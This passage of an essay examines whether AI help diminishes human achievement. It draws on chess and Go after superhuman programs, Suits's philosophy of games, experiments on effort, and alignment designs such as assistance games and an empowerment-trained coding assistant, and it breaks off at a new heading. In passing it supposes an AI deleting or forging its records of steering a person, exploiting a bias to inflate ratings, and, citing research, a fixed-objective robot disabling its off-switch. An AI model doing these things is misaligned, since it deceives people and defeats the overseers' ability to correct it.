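Astronauts are a fairer comparison than surgeons because they bear the danger themselves, whereas in surgery the danger falls on a patient who wants only to get well. Astronauts don't ask for weaker heat shields either. If a chance of failure were valuable in itself, a crew would have some reason to regret an improvement that raised its chance of success from 70% to 95%. If almost everyone would simply welcome the improvement, few people can hold that value.

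Kennedy's speech fits this view. He chose a hard goal partly because it was hard, then asked for the money and engineering to make success as likely as possible. Someone can prefer difficult goals without wanting to make a chosen goal more difficult. People sometimes add obstacles on purpose, as when mountaineers climb without bottled oxygen, but mostly when they are doing the activity for its own sake.

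The sceptic's argument still doesn't justify the secret guardian. Suppose a careful crew has a 70% chance of landing and a careless one 20%. A better heat shield raises these figures to 95% and 45%, while the guardian raises both to 100%.

| | Careful crew lands | Careless crew lands | Difference made by care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ship | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Better heat shield | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
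| Guardian that guarantees the landing | 100% | 100% | None |

Both changes make the mission safer, but only the guardian makes the crew's care irrelevant to whether people reach Mars. A person can therefore welcome the heat shield and object to the guardian without valuing danger. If people designed the shield, it is also part of what they achieved.

If a ship always lands with a careful crew and never with a careless one, and this crew is certain to be careful, the mission has no objective chance of failure, but the landing still depends entirely on what the crew does. It is hard to see why that landing would be worth less than one that also needed good luck with the weather. So many people who say they want an attempt that could have failed may want the result to depend on what people do. The chance of failure would then be a proxy for that dependence, since the two usually go together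 in human projects. A guardian that guarantees the landing removes the dependence, but one that saves only the crew's lives keeps it without letting them die if the mission fails.

Some explorers may also want to set out when nobody, including an AI, could know how the journey will end. A perfectly reliable crew on a perfectly predictable ship wouldn't give them that. But even these explorers would presumably want to hear about a cracked fuel line before launch, and an AI that valued the chance of failure for its own sake would have a reason not to tell them.

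## Chess, Go and other chosen difficulties

People who play games make things harder for themselves on purpose. A chess player could get better moves from her phone than from the world champion, but she competes without it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. We can therefore look at what people did once a machine was better at something they had spent years learning.

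### Chess after Deep Blue

Millions more people took up chess. Averre (2026) reports in *Chess is booming* that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members. They played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Averre credits the pandemic, smartphones and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Superhuman computers clearly didn't put most people off, though many members have surely not played for years, and the figures don't show whether chess would be even more popular if computers were bad at it.

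Chess players accept a lot of help from computers, but not during a game. The laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, forbid players to use any outside source of information or advice while playing. Chess.com bans engines, the programs that calculate the best moves, and closes the accounts of people it catches using them. Between games, players use engines to prepare their openings and find their mistakes.

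Fairness is one reason for these rules, since a player with an engine would beat one without. But people also solve chess puzzles alone, with no opponent to cheat, and they don't usually look up the answer first. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players have days to think about each move, allows engines, which is fair because everyone may use them. Its players work hard at choosing which lines the engine should examine, and their top-level games nearly always end in draws. Some people evidently enjoy this, but far fewer than play ordinary chess.

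AI threatens human achievement less in chess than in medicine, because nobody ever needed the result of a chess game. Deep Blue ended the human claim to be best at chess, but it didn't take over any work that players had been doing for other people.

### Lee Sedol stops and Shin Jin-seo goes on

Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He was 36 and had been in a long dispute with Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

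He gave a fuller explanation to the Korean reporter 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had learned Go as an art, which shouldn't have a right answer, but after AI arrived, players began to study from what was in effect an answer sheet. He had also wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing them the way, and his role lost its meaning once he had to follow the AI instead. He said with a laugh that he was the first person to lose his job to AI, but that he would still agree to play AlphaGo if he could go back.

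Lee could still have beaten nearly every human player. He seems to have lost something closer to what the mathematicians lost in October, the chance to find things out first. Rules can keep computers out of a match but can't stop them from discovering the best moves. So players who care about the contest still have it, but those who care about advancing the theory of the game now have a much stronger competitor.

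Lee Se-dol hasn't given up on human Go altogether. "The human game can continue," he says in The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*. 오마이뉴스's *AI에 이겨본 유일한 사람 이세돌 "인간의 스토리 여전히 중요"* (2026) covers a speech in which he asked whether the great games of the past had become meaningless now that professionals learn from AI. He thought they kept their worth because of the stories behind them.

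Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, grew up with these programs and still competes. In July he played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the strongest Go program. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying beforehand that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game.

Ratings suggest how unlikely a human is to beat a top Go program. The Elo system turns a gap of *D* points into the weaker player's expected score, 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)). *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has passed 3,900. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 would be 1,285 points behind and would win about one game in 1,600.

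The organisers therefore gave Shin Jin-seo a two-stone handicap. Many experts thought that even one win would be a success. He lost the first game through a mistake in one corner, after the computer had put his chances above 99%, then won the other two. Such an estimate is based on the position and can be badly wrong about a human player's chances of winning from it. The handicap turned a hopeless task into a difficult one that he could still fail.

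In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says his result doesn't compare with Lee's single win in 2016, but that it was worth showing that humans can still hold their own. He also had other reasons to play, since he earned 250 million won (about $180,000) and a luxury car.

### What players learned from the machines

Professional Go players now make better moves than they did before AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). For each move, they had KataGo choose its own best move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after either one. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance and the human's 52%, the human's move scores 97 out of 100.

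The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not found in their records. The table shows their estimates in percentage points, compared with a familiar move before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
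| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Before AI, departing from known play cost a professional about 0.6 points on average. Afterwards it cost about 0.1, and players departed earlier.

The players might have improved simply by memorising the computer's moves. That would matter for achievement, because a player who repeats moves she doesn't understand is less competent than her results suggest. So the researchers looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement. Play also improved in two situations where memory can't explain much of the gain: after move 20, when nearly every position is one nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just left the computer's recommended line.

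A natural experiment helps rule out other causes, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Korean players who had no access to the new programs during military service didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. A further study found that young players gained considerably more than older ones. In 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), Lee says the top players make the best use of AI, so the gap between them and the rest has widened.

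AI changed the broad pattern of Go openings less than people expected. Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018 and then settled again, and no new families of openings appeared. Variety had reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies (2026)* therefore warns against blaming AI for sameness that the internet and larger groups of players had already begun to cause.

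Players also seem to have taken on harder positions, using AI to prepare for difficulty that it could have removed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another, which they call tension. A player can lower the tension by settling one part of the board before starting on the next. In professional games it rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because the rise began years before it, although weaker programs were already improving by then. Human errors still accumulate late in the middle of the game, when several fights are open at once.

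### Suits's definition of a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known explanation of why people choose such difficulties. Suits thinks that to play a game is to pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the players accept the rules because doing so makes the activity possible. In short, playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

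The last condition excludes a clerk who fills in pointless forms. He also uses an inefficient method, but he would abandon it if his employer let him, whereas a golfer who stopped using clubs would no longer be playing golf.

Games are awkward for an optimiser. A powerful AI that thought the golfer's goal was to get the ball in the hole would put it there at once. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay "High Challenge" observed that people call an extraordinarily efficient method an invention in real life but cheating in a game.

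The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why an AI might make this mistake even if it watched people closely. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he distinguishes achievement play, in which a person really wants to win, from striving play, in which she temporarily adopts the desire to win because she wants the struggle. His evidence includes party games such as Twister, in which players have the most fun when they fall over, but only if they were trying to stay up.

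During the game, a striving player acts exactly like someone who cares only about winning, so an AI that learned her values from her moves alone would conclude that she'd like help. Her choice of games is better evidence, and the AI would have to consider that too. If she played only people 400 Elo points below her, she would score about 91%. But chess websites mostly pair people of similar strength, and players keep coming back even though they score only about half.

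### A Utopia with nothing left to do

Suits also imagines a Utopia where machines provide whatever people want as soon as they think of it. Nobody there has any reason to do something except for its own sake, and Suits concludes that the only thing left to do is play games. One man in the dialogue builds houses, although he could have one just by asking, and another does scientific research, although the computers already hold the answers. Both are playing games, because they have turned down the efficient method.

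Suits thought such a life would be the ideal of existence. But at the end of the book his hero, the Grasshopper, has a vision in which the Utopians learn that their work is only a game. They decide that their lives are not worth living, and they vanish.

Hurka's article "Games and the Good" (2006) defends part of this ideal. He argues that succeeding at something difficult is good, and that loving what is good is a further good. A golfer who accepts the rules partly because they make golf difficult has both. On Aristotle's view, an activity aimed at a further goal gets its value from that goal, but in golf the goal seems to matter only because of the activity, since nobody cares about getting balls into holes for its own sake. Hurka doesn't think games are the highest good, though. He also gives weight to what an achievement produces, so on his view the Utopians would have something valuable,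 but less valuable than what a malaria researcher has today.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke doubts that we can picture Suits's Utopia well enough to want it. Suits says that its people will need wonderful games to keep boredom away, and that we should start inventing them now, but he doesn't describe any. Yorke tries to work out what they could be. He excludes boxing, and games that depend on lying, such as Diplomacy, because nobody in Utopia harms or wrongs anyone. He also excludes games of pure luck, and games with a known winning strategy, such as tic-tac-toe. He excludes games of pure skill, including chess, because people with endless time would exhaust them, and he can't imagine what games would be left.

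He has set the standard very high. People agree to be deceived when they play Diplomacy, so nobody is wronged. And people don't automatically gain a machine's knowledge of a game. In 2007 computer scientists proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and people still play it. Solving a game might make it less interesting, though. *Mixture of Masters (2026)* reports a survey in which 70% of respondents said that individual style would lose its meaning if chess were solved, although all of them thought surprise would still matter between human players. Style is only one of the things people enjoy in chess.

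Yorke's other objection is harder to answer from the evidence. He thinks people are so shaped by needs that a society without any would have values we can't understand. Today's chess players live in a society full of needs, where professionals play for money and amateurs have jobs. Chess.com's membership shows that people like games as part of a life that also contains other things, which is very different from a life of games.

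### Curing a disease that is already cured

Suppose an AI has eliminated malaria and published the treatment. The medical researcher and two friends agree not to read the paper and try to find their own treatment using laboratory equipment from 2020. They are playing a game by Suits's definition. Yorke would call it a game by default, because the research became a game only when machines made it unnecessary.

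Nobody would die while they looked. They would need skill and years of effort, and they might fail, but they would come to understand the parasite in a way they might not by reading the answer. On Hurka's account, that has some value. People restore steam locomotives and sail replicas of Viking ships, so somebody would probably enjoy this too.

The researchers couldn't finish this game, however, because showing that a treatment works requires patients, and there wouldn't be any. It would be wrong to give people malaria to test a drug that nobody needed. The researchers could stop at killing parasites in a dish, or they could use the AI only as a referee and ask it whether their drug would have worked.

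The game would also give the researcher no way to help people who are ill, which is what first drew her to malaria. It might satisfy her wish to use her training on a problem worthy of it. That could be most of what some scientists wanted, but others would find the game faintly ridiculous.

### Fun to play, not only to win

In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Those games include tasks that take effort, so people will want programs to play the hard parts for them, until someone notices that it would be simpler to make the games easy. The process ends with a person looking forever at a screen that displays "YOU WIN".

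He concludes that people need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to have reached, which in his terms means valuing whole histories and not only the state of the world at the end. A cure that an AI steered a researcher toward differs only in its history from one the researcher discovered without steering. One reader answered that the final state already includes people's memories. But the researcher remembers the same three years in both cases, and the only trace of the steering might be in the AI's records, which it could delete.

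Yudkowsky wants a runner to win by her own ability and will, and to have a real chance of losing. He objects to an outside agent having chosen her to win, not to physical determinism. This fits the suggestion that people who want a mission that could fail may really want its result to depend on the crew. Another reader wanted more than that, saying he doesn't much enjoy a game unless he fails repeatedly until he becomes good at it.

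Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. If you had spent twenty years on a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence then offered you one for thirty dollars, he thinks you should take it.

A reader who likes baking fruitcakes was half right to infer that we would get the AI to achieve any goal that is actually important, and could then enjoy our journeys without needing a destination. A baker still needs a goal while she is baking, because if she doesn't care whether the cake rises, she is only mixing ingredients. Nguyen's striving player needs the desire to win for the same reason, even if she drops it an hour later.

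The inference also leads back to a division of labour in which AI meets people's urgent needs and leaves them the goals they can safely fail at. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this, since he calls curing cancer worthwhile now but not a plausible goal for a galactic civilisation.

### Experiments on effort

Most people avoid effort when they can, and tend to choose the easier of two tasks that pay the same. Yet they also value things more when they have worked for them. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola reviewed the evidence for both tendencies in 2018 and called the combination the effort paradox.

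In the classic experiment, from 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about the psychology of sex. To get in, a third of them had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, another third read milder words aloud, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to a recording they believed was the group's discussion. It was about the sexual behaviour of animals, and Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion 97.6 out of 135 on average, compared with 81.8 for those who had read the milder words and 80.2 for those who had read nothing.

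In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely published experiments on what they called the IKEA effect. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered 78 cents for it on average, while people who received the same box ready-made offered 48 cents. In another experiment, people who folded paper cranes and frogs offered 23 cents for their own, nearly as much as others offered for an expert's. Others offered only 5 cents for the amateurs' work. The effect depended on finishing. People who completed a box offered $1.46 for it, but those whom the experimenters stopped two steps before the end offered 59 cents.

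Both experiments measured how people valued a result. In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues studied the work itself in four experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did a task such as writing a post or a performance review, some with a chatbot's help, and then did a different task. Those who had help wrote better texts, but did no better than the others once they worked alone. When they went from using the chatbot to working alone, their interest in the work fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%, although they felt more in control.

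If people simply enjoyed effort, they should have been glad to have the work back. Perhaps the second task seemed tedious because the first had been so easy. A researcher had also assigned the tasks, and few people would choose to write performance reviews for enjoyment. But the result is a reason for caution about an AI that helps people all day and leaves them to find their own challenges in the evening, because the help may make them less inclined to look for any.

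*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a contest to write funny captions. People with a language model's help had more ideas and made less effort. Teams of people and AI took the top places, though the funniest captions came mostly from people working alone. Those who had used AI also felt less ownership of the result. This suggests that they noticed a loss of authorship even in a caption, but not necessarily that they minded it enough to refuse the help.

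### Do people value effort only because they have made it?

Aronson and Mills explained their result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a boring group can feel better by deciding that the group is interesting. This explanation could be used to argue against valuing achievement at all. People would come to think their struggles worthwhile whether or not they were, so their belief is no evidence of value. On this view, the researcher defends her years at the bench for the same reason the women praised the recording.

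If that were right, the researcher would be like the miser. Once she understood where her love of effort came from, she might stop wanting the effort, and an AI could then provide the cure without taking anything from her.

The experiments support less than this. The women overrated the group, not the ordeal, and nobody asked for a second list of obscene words. The effect also works for costs that involve no accomplishment. In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks, and stronger shocks made women like a dull group more if they believed that the shocks were a test for joining. That can hardly be the same thing as a climber's pride. The unfinished boxes don't fit the argument well either, because people who had done most of the work had nearly as much effort to justify as those who had finished. (An unfinished box is also a worse box, so this is only a hint.)

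Beginners' choices are a better test, because nobody can need to justify an effort she hasn't made yet. Chess.com has gained more than 240 million members since 2020, and many of them must have been beginners who chose a difficult game before they had spent years studying it. Their choice counts against the debunking argument, but it doesn't prove that they valued difficulty for itself, since they may have hoped for fun, company or a chance to show off.

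People also admire other people's effort. Justin Kruger and colleagues showed in 2004 that readers rated a poem more highly if they believed it had taken the poet 18 hours rather than 4. The readers had made no effort of their own to justify, but they may have taken the long hours as a sign that the poem was good. So there are at least two ways to explain away the value of effort, as self-justification or as a sign of quality, and they make different predictions.

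| Test | People are justifying their own effort | People take effort as a sign of quality | People value achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harder task in advance, for the same result | No | No | Yes |
| Valuing a result more after pain or embarrassment that takes no skill | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Admiring someone else's effort when the quality is already known | No | No | Yes |
| Still valuing the effort after learning about these biases | Less | Less, once they know the quality | Yes |

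Most people probably show more than one of these patterns. A fair experiment would first tell half the participants about effort justification, the bias Aronson and Mills studied, and then let everyone choose between a hard puzzle and an easy one with the same prize. Afterwards, it would tell some of those who had solved the hard puzzle that a program had secretly steered them towards the answer. Anyone who cared only about an enjoyable challenge should not mind, because they have already had it. If people who knew about the bias still chose the hard puzzle and still minded the steering, effort justification would be a poor explanation of what they wanted.

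The opposite result wouldn't prove that people are wrong to value effort, because they can come to care about something for a bad reason and find good ones later.

An AI that relied on people's ratings afterwards could use the bias to raise them, whether or not real achievement matters. Norton and colleagues repeat a well-known story about instant cake mixes, which cooks supposedly disliked until the makers left out the egg and had people add a fresh one. An AI could do the same with a cure by completing all the work except one easy step, which it left for the researcher. She might be prouder of the cure than if the AI had handed it to her finished, but she would have achieved almost nothing.

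## An AI designed to leave achievements to people

A better assistant would leave the researcher the part of the work she wants to do, rather than one easy step at the end. People already do this for each other. For example, an editor who knows how to fix a weak chapter often sends it back with a question, because the author wants to write the book herself.

To build an AI that holds back like this, designers have to give it an objective that can depend on who did the work. The AI also has to find out whether a particular person cares, since many people just want the answer.

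### Scoring the end state or the whole history

An AI could score a plan by how the world will be at the end, or by everything that happens along the way. A history *h* lists every state of the world and every action, whether a person's or the AI's, from start to finish. The expected scores of a plan *a* are:

End state: E(a) = Σ P(final state | a) × v(final state), summed over all final states

History: H(a) = Σ P(h | a) × u(h), summed over all histories

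The steered cure and the discovered cure can end in the same state, with the disease gone, the researcher proud and the AI's records of the steering deleted. E then gives them the same score, whatever v is. H can score them differently because the AI planted clues in only one history, though an objective over histories doesn't have to value authorship.

Reinforcement learning usually uses a score between these two. The AI gets a reward R at each step, based on the current state and action, and a history's score is the sum of its rewards. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such sums can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise.

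Some wishes about authorship have the same problem. Suppose a project has two steps, and the researcher wants to do at least one of them herself. She doesn't mind which, and doing both is no better. If she does the first step, it makes no difference who does the second, so the reward for the second step must be the same whoever does it. That means the score also can't depend on who does the second step when the AI has done the first, so the AI gets the same score for doing both steps as for leaving the second to her.

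Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no reward on states and actions can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, which has the same structure, three of four possible behaviours are acceptable, and any reward that makes all three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. They also give an efficient way to check whether any such reward can express a given task.

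Designers can get around this by adding to the state a record of who did what. But the record has to be accurate. If the AI can edit it, the objective is again defined over reports, and the AI can score well by forging them.

Scoring whole histories also makes a person's values harder to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her behaviour fits a preference for apples equally as well as it fits a strange objective that gives a score of 1 to buying exactly that fruit in that order and 0 to everything else. The AI therefore has to start with a limited set of plausible theories about what a person wants. If none of them includes authorship, the AI will never conclude that the person cares about it.

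### Inferring whether she wants to contribute

In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan defined these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), writing the payoff as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where *s* is the state of the world, a_H the human's action, a_R the robot's action and θ what the person cares about. Because the payoff takes both actions into account, it can depend on who does the work.

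The AI starts with probabilities for different values of θ and updates them as it watches. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports Russell's view that a request gives the AI a clue to a person's wishes but is "not ground truth."

Suppose the AI thinks the medical researcher is equally likely to value only the cure or to value contributing to it as well. She says "I want it cured". She would be just as likely to say this in either case, so the odds stay even. The AI then offers her a finished answer, and she declines it.

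| | She values only the cure | She also values contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the offer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that she would decline | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability after she declines | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

Suppose contributing is worth 4 to her if she values it, and the delay subtracts 2 whether or not she does. If *p* is the probability that she values contributing, the expected benefit of holding back rather than handing over the answer is 4*p* − 2. This was zero before the offer and is about 1.4 after she declines, so the AI should let her work.

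If she accepts instead, *p* falls to about 0.31 and holding back is worth about −0.8, so the AI should give her the answer. The offer is therefore useful in itself, and because the AI expects her to decline 35% of the time, it is worth about 0.5 on average.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1 chance that someone who valued only the cure would decline. She might decline because she doubts the answer is right, or because she is busy. If that chance were 0.4, her refusal would raise *p* only to 0.6, and holding back would be worth just 0.4. The AI could test whether she doubts the answer by offering evidence that it is correct. If she still doesn't want to see the answer, doubt becomes a less likely explanation.

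Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to accept her refusal. Conn describes a related result in which a robot with a fixed objective will disable its off-switch, but one that is unsure what people want will treat being switched off as evidence that its plan was bad. Similarly, an AI that was certain she wanted only the cure would see her refusal as an obstacle and might try to persuade her to change her mind.

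People who know that an AI is learning from them may also act partly to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes earlier work showing that, in the best pairs of strategies, the person chooses actions that inform the robot, and the robot interprets them as deliberate signals. The researcher might decline an answer she would like to read, to teach the AI to leave her next project alone.

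According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies of assistance games mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas its own environment has about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate over repeated rounds. But even 10^400 goals won't help if they all describe results. An AI that considered only results would take the researcher's refusal to mean that she wanted a different cure, and would offer her one.

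Her later choices may also be poor evidence of what she wanted at the start. If the AI gives her finished answers for five years, she may lose the habit of working without them and stop declining them. The AI would then conclude that she values only the cure, though it had helped to make that true. As Kanwal and Tran argue, the objective of only satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish between respecting a person's agency and shaping what she wants.

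The delay in this example causes a loss of only 2. If patients were dying of the disease, the loss would be far too large for her wish to outweigh.

### Extrapolated volition

An AI could instead try to work out what people would want on reflection. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes would agree. The proposal allows for human authorship, because people might decide on reflection that they want to make some discoveries themselves. They might even want an AI that rarely intervenes.

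It is difficult to find out what people would want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want here, because ants that could understand the choice would hardly be ants.

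The choice between making a discovery and being given one is easier for a scientist to understand than relativity is for an ant. But a scientist who knows enough to judge may still be very different from the person who wanted to make the discovery.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises another problem. People's values change through drift and deliberate choice as well as through learning. After ten years of reflection, the researcher might care more about the craft of research, or she might care only about patients. If neither version of her is better informed, extrapolation gives the AI no reason to follow one over the other.

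Some people may also want to do their own reflecting. If the AI calculates what the researcher would conclude after ten years and acts on it today, it has done reflecting she might have wanted to do herself. The AI could respect this wish too, but only by waiting for her to think.

### Free to Optimize

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. He identifies two ways help from something much more intelligent could harm people. The help might be so strong that their choices no longer affect the outcome, or they might trust it so much that they stop trying.

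In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. On one view you made 99.975% of the money, but on another your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the full million if you had done nothing. He compares this AI with one that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and lets you add to it.

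| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives far more help but leaves the result much more up to you.

Yudkowsky then imagines that the second AI gave you $1,000,000 because it had predicted what you would earn and wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The payments and your work would be the same as before, but he thinks your choices would again make no difference. So even an objective over histories can miss whether your choices matter, unless the history includes the AI's plans for situations that never arose. The secret guardian on the flight to Mars had such a plan, even on flights when it did nothing.

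Yudkowsky considers the objection that this makes the value of help depend on how the AI reached its decision, not just on what it did. He replies that people can care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, and an AI that respects their preferences has to respect this one too. A reader suggested that the AI's reasoning matters less than what it would have done if the user had put in more or less effort. That seems right, and it is easier to check, because a designer can run the same AI with a hardworking user and a lazy one and see whether the results differ.

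Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that a powerful AI improve the rules of the world and then stop meddling. People could learn the rules and use them, as they learned to use gravity to build aeroplanes. He compares this to courts following precedent, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around. A rule for research might be that the AI will check anyone's results but won't suggest treatments for harmless conditions unless asked.

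Readers doubted that the rules could be simple enough, since the improvements people want may be too complicated for rules that can be applied without intelligence. A fixed rule would also stop the AI from helping in some cases where nearly everyone would want it to. Yudkowsky again makes an exception for curing cancer.

### Training an assistant to leave the decisions

Researchers have a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens, which they call empowerment. It is based on mutual information:

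I(A; S) = uncertainty about the future S − uncertainty about S once we know the person's action A

When a person chooses at random between two doors, her choice provides one bit of information about where she will end up if the doors lead to different rooms, and none if they lead to the same room. When the AI tops up her earnings, her choices likewise provide no information about how much she will end up with.

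Ellis, Myers and colleagues used this idea to train a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Ordinary assistants often write a long block of code that contains one wrong guess, which the user then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

The researchers took existing programs and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how predictable the rest was. They trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. This method doesn't require anyone to tell the assistant what the program is for. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.99 after the first word, 0.94 after the second and 0.38 after the third. With a threshold of 0.8,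 the assistant writes two words and leaves the third to the programmer.

In simulations, another language model played the programmer. On average, it solved hard problems almost three times as often with this assistant as with one trained on continuations chosen without regard to how predictable they were.

The researchers also tested the method on 18 people, who worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which.

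| | Trained to empower | Ordinary, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People therefore preferred an assistant that did less, at least when the alternative often guessed wrong. We can't tell whether they would still prefer it to one that always guessed right. The study also didn't test what participants could do afterwards without help, so "empower" here means having more influence while using the assistant, not becoming a better programmer.

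The method assumes that predictable work isn't worth leaving to people. This is reasonable for the routine parts of a program, but what counts as predictable depends on the model. A much stronger model might predict most of what the medical researcher would try over the next three years, and under the same rule it would do most of that work for her.

Empowerment also leaves out difficulty. A button that cures the disease gives the researcher enormous influence over the result, but pressing it would hardly be an achievement. To protect achievement, an AI would have to value the person's skill and effort as well as her influence.

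### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a general-purpose AI should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values too.

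On this approach, the AI could draw on what people already expect from laboratory technicians and research supervisors, so it wouldn't need an exact probability that the researcher values contributing. But those expectations conflict, since a technician who kept quiet about a solution would be doing the job badly, while a supervisor who did so might be a good teacher. The paper suggests that the people affected should negotiate the standards.

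It also identifies a risk for assistants with more than one mode. Suppose users rate an assistant 9 on average when it gives answers and 6 when it teaches. If it tries to maximise its total rating, it has a reason to steer people away from lessons. The paper suggests training the AI to treat histories with different modes as incomparable, so that it does its best in whichever mode the user picks but has no preference between modes. Nobody yet knows how to do this on a large scale.

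Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

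The passage on reliance is about skills and dependence, not who deserves credit for a discovery. The researcher's wish to find the cure herself could still be one of the "background desiderata", Anthropic's term for unstated preferences that a response should respect. But the constitution doesn't make holding back the default. It says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and expresses hope that AI will run experiments to defeat diseases. It also says that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions.

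Chatbots with study modes already leave some of the work to the student by asking questions and offering hints instead of giving a finished solution. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of this behaviour. A simulated student asks for help with a topic such as overfitting (when a statistical model fits its data too closely) and asks the assistant not to state the answer. A good response gives the background the student needs and leaves the last step to them.

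A student who turns on a study mode has said what they want, so the AI has much less to infer. But they can usually get the full answer by turning the mode off or opening another chatbot. Knowing that help is always there may lead them to stop trying, which is the second danger Yudkowsky described. Some people might therefore want a lock that makes the AI withhold the answer until, say, Friday, even if they beg for it sooner.

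### Invented obstacles and disguised help

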